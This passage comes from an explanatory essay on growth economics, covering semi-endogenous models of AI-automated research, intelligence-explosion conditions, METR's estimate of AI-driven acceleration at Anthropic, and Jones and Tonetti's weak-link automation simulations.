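The slowdown is a bigger problem for Hanson's estimates than for the general idea of growth modes. Growth of 3 to 4 percent could be the full speed of the industrial mode, and the faster growth of the 1950s and 1960s a temporary deviation. If industry's true doubling time is 20 years instead of Hanson's 6.3, growth became about 45 times faster than under farming. Another speed-up of the same size would give a doubling time of about five months instead of two weeks.

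Neither reading rules out another acceleration. Garfinkel says that someone who accepts that growth has jumped twice, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. Roodman notes that Hanson's modes, each much shorter than the last, would also lead towards infinite growth if the sequence continued. The readings differ on how growth should have changed since 1960, and continuous acceleration predicted this less accurately.

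The demographic transition can explain this failure even if Kremer's account of the past is right. If people no longer turn extra output into extra children, a curve fitted to centuries in which they did will overestimate growth. Davidson warns against trusting the combined models too much, because economists designed them to fit a pattern they already knew. But the change in family size has been measured, and it removes the mechanism that Roodman's extrapolation relies on. That mechanism would return only if higher output again produced more researchers, human or artificial.

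## What changes when machines do the research

An economy can build a computer much faster than it can raise and educate a researcher. If computers could do research, higher output would again lead to more research, as it did when better harvests fed more children. Better software would also let the same computers do more research. Semi-endogenous theory needs only one change to cover this case, which is replacing the number of human researchers with AI labour.

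### Computing power in place of people

Suppose AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power devoted to it, and let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research a given computer can do. If a new program does the same work with half the computing power, the same machines can do the work of twice as many researchers. AI labour is therefore

R = C × A

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this step to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 modelled AI researchers speeding up the progress of computer chips. Putting C × A into Jones's equation for new ideas gives

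growth rate of A = (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a fixed amount of computing power, each doubling of the software level A now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It adds AI labour, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and it makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Together they multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, slows if λ is less than β, and stays constant if the two are equal.

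When λ is above β, growth is hyperbolic, and the equation reaches infinity after

years = 1 / ((λ − β) × g)

where g is today's growth rate. Computer chips, with a β of 0.2 if λ is 1, are the most favourable example in the historical record. If software behaved like chips and its efficiency grew 35 percent a year at first, the time left would be 1 divided by 0.8 × 0.35, or about 3.6 years. Growth would rise to 49 percent after one year, 80 percent after two and 219 percent after three.

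For the whole American economy β is about 3, and ideas have been adding about 1 percent a year to incomes. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in technology also made AI researchers 1 percent more productive. The growth rate after t years would then be

1 percent / (1 + 2 × 0.01 × t)

If a fixed number of computers does the research, the growth rate halves in 50 years and falls to a third of its initial level in 100. With a fixed number of human researchers, it would halve in about 33 years. Replacing the humans with computers helps surprisingly little because research gets harder with the cube of the technology level, and the gain in AI labour offsets only one of those three powers.

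Both examples assume that λ is 1. If it is 0.5, both values of β are also half as large, so the ratio of λ to β, which determines whether growth explodes, stays the same. Software that behaved like chips would still explode, but after 7 years instead of 3.6, because λ and β are smaller. Growth in the second example would take 100 years to halve.

In these equations A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that the equations describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers keeps growing but their quality stays the same. AI companies would surely also try to make each system more capable, so he considers the model something of a lower bound. But he warns that unlimited computing power might not produce an AI that does well at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may stall on other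 tasks.

### Growth that follows machines instead of people

Companies also keep adding computing power. Suppose C grows at a constant rate c. The growth rate of ideas can then stay constant if the extra computers exactly offset the rising difficulty of research:

λc = (β − λ) × g

which gives, for β above λ,

g = λc / (β − λ)

With human researchers, the same calculation gave λn/β. With machines, the growth rate of computing power replaces the population growth rate n, and the denominator is smaller because better software adds to the supply of labour. The theory's main implication for AI is that ideas can keep growing when the population is constant or shrinking, as long as the stock of machines keeps growing.

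The table shows the long-run growth rate of ideas when λ is 1.

| β | Computing power grows 2 percent a year | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2 | 6 |

Even with a β of 3, computing power that grew 10 percent a year would support idea growth of 5 percent a year, about fifteen times what a population growing 1 percent a year can support. Growth of 30 percent or more is also possible without λ exceeding β, if β is only slightly above λ and computing power grows rapidly.

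Growth would take time to reach its long-run rate. If ideas grow 1 percent a year when AI takes over research, β is 3 and computing power grows 10 percent a year, the growth rate of ideas rises to about 2 percent after 10 years and 3.2 percent after 20. It reaches 3 percent, halfway from 1 percent to the long-run rate of 5 percent, after about 18 years. A sudden increase in AI labour at the start would speed up growth at first but would not change the long-run rate.

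### Who pays for the computers

Computing power grows when companies spend more on computers or when computers get better, but spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles I. Jones therefore considered research machines that the economy builds out of its own output.

Their argument is easiest to follow if capital stays in proportion to output and the population is constant. Better ideas raise output by a power of σ, once investment has caught up. The economy then has proportionally more machines, and if machines do all the research,

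growth rate of A = A^(λσ) × A^(−β)

up to a constant. Growth explodes if λσ is above β, or equivalently if γ, the overall degree of increasing returns, is above 1. This is the same loop that ran through births before people began having smaller families, with factories in place of parents. Jones's assumed γ of 1/3 is much too low for an explosion. The higher but more doubtful estimates from historical migration lie on both sides of the threshold.

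This condition counts only the number of machines. If better ideas also make each machine a more efficient researcher, AI labour rises by a power of 1 + σ and the condition becomes

λ × (1 + σ) > β

With λ and σ at 1, β has to be below 2. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the estimate of 3 for the American economy is still too high.

What happens below the threshold complicates the claim that growth no longer depends on population. If people still have to make the goods that pay for the computers, output grows at σg + n, and so does computing power. Substituting this for c gives

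g = λn / (β − λ − λσ)

If λ and σ are 1 and β is 3, ideas grow as fast as the population. That is three times the rate with human researchers, but it falls to zero when population growth does. Growth can continue without depending on population for decades if companies spend a rising share of output on computing power. For this to last permanently, the machines must also be able to raise output without more people.

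Aghion and his co-authors examined that case too. If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is proportional to capital, and a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce. Suppose each dollar of machinery produces 30 cents of output a year, a fifth of output goes into new machinery, and 4 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 6 − 4 = 2 percent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 12 − 4 = 8 percent a year. Steady technological progress is therefore enough to make economic growth accelerate without limit.

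The three economists distinguish this from a true singularity. In what they call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Automating production while ideas advance steadily leads to a Type I explosion, and automating research with a γ above 1 leads to a Type II explosion. Both results assume that machines can take over every essential task.

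### Spillovers between fields

A field whose progress would fade on its own could still take part in explosive growth if it helped other fields. Better chips, for example, provide more AI labour for software research, and better software provides more for chip design. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which extends semi-endogenous theory to networks of innovating sectors.

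They summarise the returns to research in a field by the ratio r = λ/β. A 1 percent increase in research labour can eventually raise the level of technology by r percent. Ord uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, but both versions of r are above 1 exactly when λ is above β.

That makes the simplest network easy to work out. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and that improvements in either one increase AI labour in proportion. One percent more AI labour eventually supports λ/β percent better software, and the corresponding percentage of improvement in chips. Together these increase AI labour again. If the total is more than 1 percent, every round of improvement is larger than the one before. Growth with a fixed number of chips therefore explodes if

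(λ/β for software) + (λ/β for chips) > 1

If λ is 1 and β is 1.5 for software and 2.5 for chips, the ratios λ/β are 0.67 and 0.40. Neither field could explode alone, because each ratio is below 1, but together they can, because the ratios sum to 1.07.

Even past the threshold, an explosion could be decades away. If software in this example improved 20 percent a year and chips 12 percent, the equations would take about 50 years to reach infinity. The simple condition also leaves out the factories and equipment that better chips require, which could slow progress even if the designs came quickly.

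Estimates of the returns to AI software research are too uncertain to say whether software could explode by itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for λ/β from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If λ is 1, these values imply very different futures for a fixed stock of computers:

| λ/β | β | Growth rate after software efficiency doubles |
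|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | about a third of the earlier rate |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 12 percent higher |
| 3.6 | 0.28 | 65 percent higher |

At the middle value, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, so all the doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first.

The need for experiments could push these figures down. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI the tests themselves use a lot of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

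software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

up to a constant. With computing power fixed, improvements in software raise only the first term. A ratio of 1.2 for total research effort would then become 0.66 for labour alone, which is below the threshold. The reduction would be smaller if better software also made experiments cheaper to run.

### The time each improvement takes

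In all these equations, improvement is continuous, and every gain in software immediately helps to find the next one. In reality, someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do research. Ord argues that this delay makes a true singularity much harder to reach.

He defines the "generation time" as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. If that time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite.

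The table applies Ord's argument to the chip-like example. It compares the continuous equation with a version in which AI systems improve once every six months, by an amount set by the growth rate at the start of each period. Software efficiency starts at 1.

| Years | Continuous improvement | One improvement every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| 3.5 | 133 | 6.4 |
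| 4 | past infinity | 11 |
| 5 | past infinity | 84 |
| 6 | past infinity | about 17,000 |

The delay removes the singularity but postpones the extreme growth by only two or three years. The version with a six-month delay would surely fail at some point too, since nobody expects one round of research to make software thousands of times more efficient.

Ord proves that reaching infinity at a finite date (a singularity) requires generation times that add up to a finite total and improvements that add up to an infinite one. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If the generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. When the generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same fixed amount each generation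 is sufficient for a singularity.

Solomonoff's 1985 example meets the condition. He supposed that AIs doing research kept doubling the speed of computers, and that each doubling let them work twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third half a year, so infinitely many would fit into four years. But chip research has needed ever more labour and capital, and a factory cannot switch to a new generation of chips in a few seconds.

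There is also a class of growth between exponential and hyperbolic. Ord's simplest case is

yearly addition to A = A × log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises forever as A does, but too slowly for A to reach infinity at a finite date. Instead, log A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. Such an equation could arise if every AI researcher contributed a little more as the number of other researchers grew. This is a narrow class of cases in the continuous model, because making dA/dt proportional to A raised to any fixed power above 1 leads to a singularity. If each improvement takes a minimum time, however, growth normally keeps accelerating without reaching infinity.

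Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. A new chip-making technology can take decades to develop, and a better way of training models can take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains from that alone would probably run out quite soon. He finds it plausible that automation would raise the growth rate from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, after which growth would be roughly exponential until it approached some limit. That sequence closely resembles one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes, although Ord is describing AI capability rather than world output.

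His argument weakens the case for literally infinite growth, which hardly anyone in the field expects, but it is a much weaker reason to expect moderate growth. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### Evidence from AI companies

In 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks trying to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

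The estimate of twice the earlier pace rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Method | Rate of progress, with the earlier rate as 1 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
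| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon do so.

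Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 percent attributed to AI is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data, with no calculation that readers could repeat.

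If the estimate is right, AI must be adding far more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it as well as on software. If the two had contributed equally to progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

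Better software also depends on computing power for experiments, not just research labour. If each has an exponent of one half, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the software speed-up, Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

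The last step applies semi-endogenous theory to a single company. Because β is above 0, keeping software progress at three times its old rate requires research effort to grow three times as fast. The company can't hire people quickly enough to achieve this, so AI's contribution would have to keep rising to hold the new pace, and rise even faster for progress to accelerate further.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use. In the model with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, when both inputs grow in proportion. Taking 55 percent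 of METR's 80 percent gives AI a share of 44 percent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it was below half. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company cannot keep increasing its research computing power faster than it can buy or build computers.

Other innovations can also speed up AI progress temporarily, even if AI contributes nothing to finding the next one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability by April 2026, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

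Google DeepMind gave a very different account of its own research. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

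A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The News International published the interview on 29 November as *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements could both be true, because AI could have become important to research while only making up for ideas getting harder to find. But the interview includes no measurement that would replace the October figures.

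The difference between Anthropic and Google could be real or could come from the measures. Benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts extrapolate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A company could therefore double its rate of progress on benchmarks with a smaller gain in the research that drives further AI progress.

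Ord also urges caution about task length as a measure, since it can approach infinity just because a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task. That would not mean the system had unlimited ability, or even that it could do everything a human researcher does.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that the company had already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the securities filing for its planned share sale, that it might meet the threshold very soon. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

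Even an undisputed doubling in the rate of software progress would not show whether λ is above β, because a sudden increase in research labour raises the growth rate in every version of the model. With λ at 0.5, ten times the labour initially makes software progress about three times as fast, whatever β is. If β is above λ, progress then slows again unless computing power grows fast enough to sustain it. If β is below λ, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computers.

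Telling these cases apart would take several years of data on software progress and on the computing power and labour behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, and that the speed-up was larger than many researchers had expected. Greenblatt, for instance, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier rate for 2026. These findings make continued acceleration over the next year more plausible, but they cover too short a period to estimate β. Ord adds that even a precise measurement over a limited range could not rule out different behaviour beyond it.

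## How tasks left to people slow the acceleration

The calculations for automated research assumed that machines do all of it. But research and production both consist of many tasks, and machines take over some long before others. If every task is necessary, the ones people still do can limit total output however good the machines become. Aghion and colleagues raised this problem for AI, and economists now call these limiting tasks weak links.

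The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. Conversable Economist recounts that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired it. Rubber seals called O-rings became brittle at a record-cold launch and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Jones gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

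### A two-task example

Suppose a law firm drafts contracts and negotiates them, and spends equally on the two tasks. Let D and N be the amounts of drafting and negotiating, each equal to 1 today. Economists usually combine tasks like this:

output = (½ × D^(−k) + ½ × N^(−k))^(−1/k), with k = (1 − ε)/ε

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If ε is close to 0, extra drafting adds almost nothing without extra negotiating. If ε is 1, the formula becomes the square root of D × N, and enough drafting can make up for any shortage of negotiating. Tasks are weak links whenever ε is below 1.

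The table shows the firm's output when drafting increases and negotiating stays the same.

| Amount of drafting | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Infinite | 1.35 | 2 | infinite |

If ε is 0.3, a program that doubles the amount of drafting gives the firm about 70 percent of the gain it would get from infinite drafting.

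### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

In a whole economy, each task adds a term to the sum inside the brackets. If markets are competitive, a term's share of that sum equals the task's share of total costs. Now suppose that tasks with a combined share s become infinitely productive. Because the power is negative, their terms fall to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Output therefore rises by a factor of

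(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive work. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and the paper assumes that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one-third for cognitive work. The table adds two larger shares.

| Share made infinitely productive | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
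|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One-half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinite software would make the economy at most a few percent richer. Infinite cognitive work would make it about 19 percent richer if ε is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent), 50 percent richer if ε is 0.5, and more than three times as rich if ε is 0.75. These are all one-time gains in the level of output. If the 50 percent gain arrived over a decade, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

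The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, which is a strong assumption when the automated tasks employed half the workforce. If all the displaced cognitive workers instead moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. By the same equation, output would rise by 48 percent with ε at 0.3 and double with ε at 0.5. Few accountants would do electrical work as well as existing electricians, so the true gain probably lies between these figures and those calculated without workers changing jobs.

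Output can also fall sharply when a weak link fails. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a result of Jones and Tonetti's for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making them ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 percent on impact. The second figure assumes an ε of 0.2, which makes k equal to 4. A tenfold loss then multiplies the tasks' term by 10,000, from 0.01 to 100 times the original sum, and output falls to 101^(−1/4), or about 0.32, of its original level. Neely compares this with a router at one radio facility in Arkansas that flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and stopped flights nationwide. Jones likewise argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI, but that someone who used it to hack the financial system could do enormous damage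 quickly.

### Evidence that tasks are hard to substitute

Nobody has measured ε directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and favour a value of 0.3, while other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. The estimates should therefore be upper limits on ε.

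Spending on computers also supports a low value. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

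### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use official figures for the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture since 1950, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a machine or a person can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

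The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and gains from other sources, such as better allocation. The last bracket is how much faster machines improve, and it applies only to the tasks they do.

To separate the two parts, the economists need to know how fast machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list up to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

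They also rely on a key assumption, that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks still left to people. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complex mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people do slowly need a lot of labour, so on this view firms automate them first.

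When a machine takes over such a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining human tasks. Each of those tasks then gets more labour, which raises measured labour productivity even if nobody works any better. With ε at 0.3, this effect adds at least 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4, percentage points a year to productivity growth. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, grew only 2.3 percent a year, so people's underlying productivity growth was at most −0.1 percent. Nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual TFP growth must therefore have come from machines. Since capital received 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

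A firm hands a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti find that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with the actual 42 percent in 2023. Further improvements to those machines would then have been worth very little.

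This effect depends heavily on ε. It is 57 percent if ε is 0.1 and 134 percent if ε is 0.5. In the second case, productivity would have fallen since 1950. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even if firms could not put them to new uses.

The automation rate matters even more. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results. If the true rate is half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and they no longer report a figure for the growth lost. ChatGPT's account of the history of American factories may be good overall, but small errors in its estimates for 1950 could change the conclusion.

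### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, the economists assume that research raises the productivity of both machines and people. Firms pay for research out of their output, so a machine that helps make goods also helps find ideas. As in earlier sections, β is 3, λ is 1 and the population grows 1 percent a year. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, while the tasks left to people limit output.

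In the March version, if AI merely continues the trends of the whole business sector, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075. In revised simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, it reaches 3 percent by about 2080. The revised simulations also show income in 2060 that is 15 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth, compared with 13 percent in the March version.

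The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March version, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May revision, growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. By 2050, income is 23.5 times what constant growth would have given, compared with 7.4 times in the March version.

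The computer-industry simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.7 percent, but the American economy has grown much more slowly than that in the 2020s. So the 13 percent is better understood as the growth rate 20 years after machines everywhere start improving at the computer industry's pace.

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three different endings:

- If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes.
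- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the economists assume people improve.
- If the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the result depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas and capital.

If AI follows past economy-wide trends, the three paths are nearly identical for the first 75 years, so whether some tasks will always need people makes little difference to growth this century. It matters much sooner if AI follows the computer industry's pace.

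If past trends continue, full automation would not produce infinite income for about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the two economists gave in February.

### The long-run growth formula

If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. The growth rate can then settle too. Research spending grows as fast as total output, which is the growth of income per person, g, plus population growth, n. More research raises the stock of ideas, and more ideas raise income. Jones and Tonetti combine the strength of both steps in one number, Φ (phi), so that

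g = Φ × (g + n)

which rearranges to

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

Φ itself comes from

Φ = (λ/β) × (effect of ideas on people + s_K/(1 − s_K) × effect of ideas on machines)

where s_K is capital's share of income. On economy-wide trends, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive and machines 4.13 percent more productive. With s_K at 0.36, the bracket is about 2.8. Dividing by a β of 3 gives a Φ of about 0.95. At the computer industry's pace, ideas improve machines more than twice as much, and Φ is 2.06.

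When Φ is 0.95, population growth of 1 percent a year eventually supports income growth of 19 percent a year. Jones's accounting without further automation gives about 0.3 percent. The formula becomes extremely sensitive as Φ approaches 1:

| Φ | Long-run growth if n is 1 percent | If n is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 percent | 0.17 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
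| 0.95 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 |
| 1 or more | growth explodes | growth explodes |

Without population growth, long-run growth fades if Φ is below 1, even at 0.95, and explodes if Φ is above 1.

We can't tell from the data which side of 1 the economy is on. Jones and Tonetti give a rough way to estimate Φ from the historical record:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − ε)) / growth of total output

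With human improvement at 0.5 percent, an automation rate of 1.7 percent, an ε of 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, this approximation gives a Φ of 0.98, slightly above the more exact 0.95. An automation rate of 1.5 percent would lower Φ to 0.88 and put long-run growth at about 7 percent a year, while a rate of 2 percent would raise Φ to 1.12 and make growth explode. ChatGPT's estimates are surely not accurate enough to distinguish between these rates.

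Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on ε. In January they used 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.40, so growth on past trends eventually exploded. In March they used 0.3, and growth no longer exploded. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that a later version uses 0.2. Lowering ε by itself slows growth, so other changes to the model must also have contributed to the faster computer-industry simulation in the revised work. The latest version is their November 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

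Forecasts for the next few decades have changed much less, because even a large Φ takes time to have an effect. On past trends, the extra income forecast for 2060 went from 19 percent in January to 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. A simplified version of the model is hyperbolic, with B = Φ − 1. With the January parameters and growth starting at 1.4 percent, it reaches infinity after 178 years. At the computer industry's pace, it takes about 23 years, and the full simulation takes roughly 40.

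### Disputes over the assumptions

Firms can sometimes reorganise their work to avoid needing a scarce task, as when online booking replaced conversations with travel agents. If AI makes such changes easier, ε could rise, which would make the first gains from automation much larger. More generally, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that parameters based on past decades will stay fixed as AI advances.

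Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, each new method raises productivity at that task and leaves ε unchanged. The estimates for capital and labour also come from firms that were free to reorganise, and they are still below 1. This reasoning works well for tractors, but less well for a redesign that removes a task altogether. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new goods could require new tasks, and it led to many of the same predictions.

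People might also improve faster than 0.5 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti chose that number by "introspection", asking how much better a college graduate without a computer is today at inverting matrices or writing essays than one in 1950. They think the difference is probably small. They count a computer's contribution as machine work, because the worker is doing a separate task alongside it.

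Coey objects that people and AI often do a task together. Suppose a program guides an electrician through rewiring an old building. Jones and Tonetti could count the diagnosis as automated and the handwork as human. But if good instructions also make the handwork faster, AI has directly improved the weak link, which is the work left to people. This effect would matter most if some tasks always need people, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

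Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment in AI. The model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker is not a new kind of input. But the model lacks a separate stock of AI workers that firms could expand much faster than they have added ordinary machinery.

Research could also concentrate on the weak links. The model has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey points out that companies have strong incentives to work on whatever limits production. Those incentives existed in the past too, so the historical automation rate already reflects them to some extent. AI could still make targeted research more effective than before.

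AI could also make research easier in general by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. This would lower β. On past trends, a small fall, from 3 to below 2.85, would raise Φ above 1, and growth would eventually explode. Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it cannot represent AI research that specifically speeds up further AI research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a semi-endogenous model with a network of innovating sectors. In that model, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

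Forecasts differ most on the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Past automation relied on machines built for one purpose, but a system that learns many tasks could remove many weak links at once. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect.

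By their figures, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate, with 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks moving to machines each year, the human share would take about 170 years to fall to 1 percent. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent, it would take a little over 70 years. Reaching 1 percent by 2030 would have required machines to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, about twenty times the historical rate.

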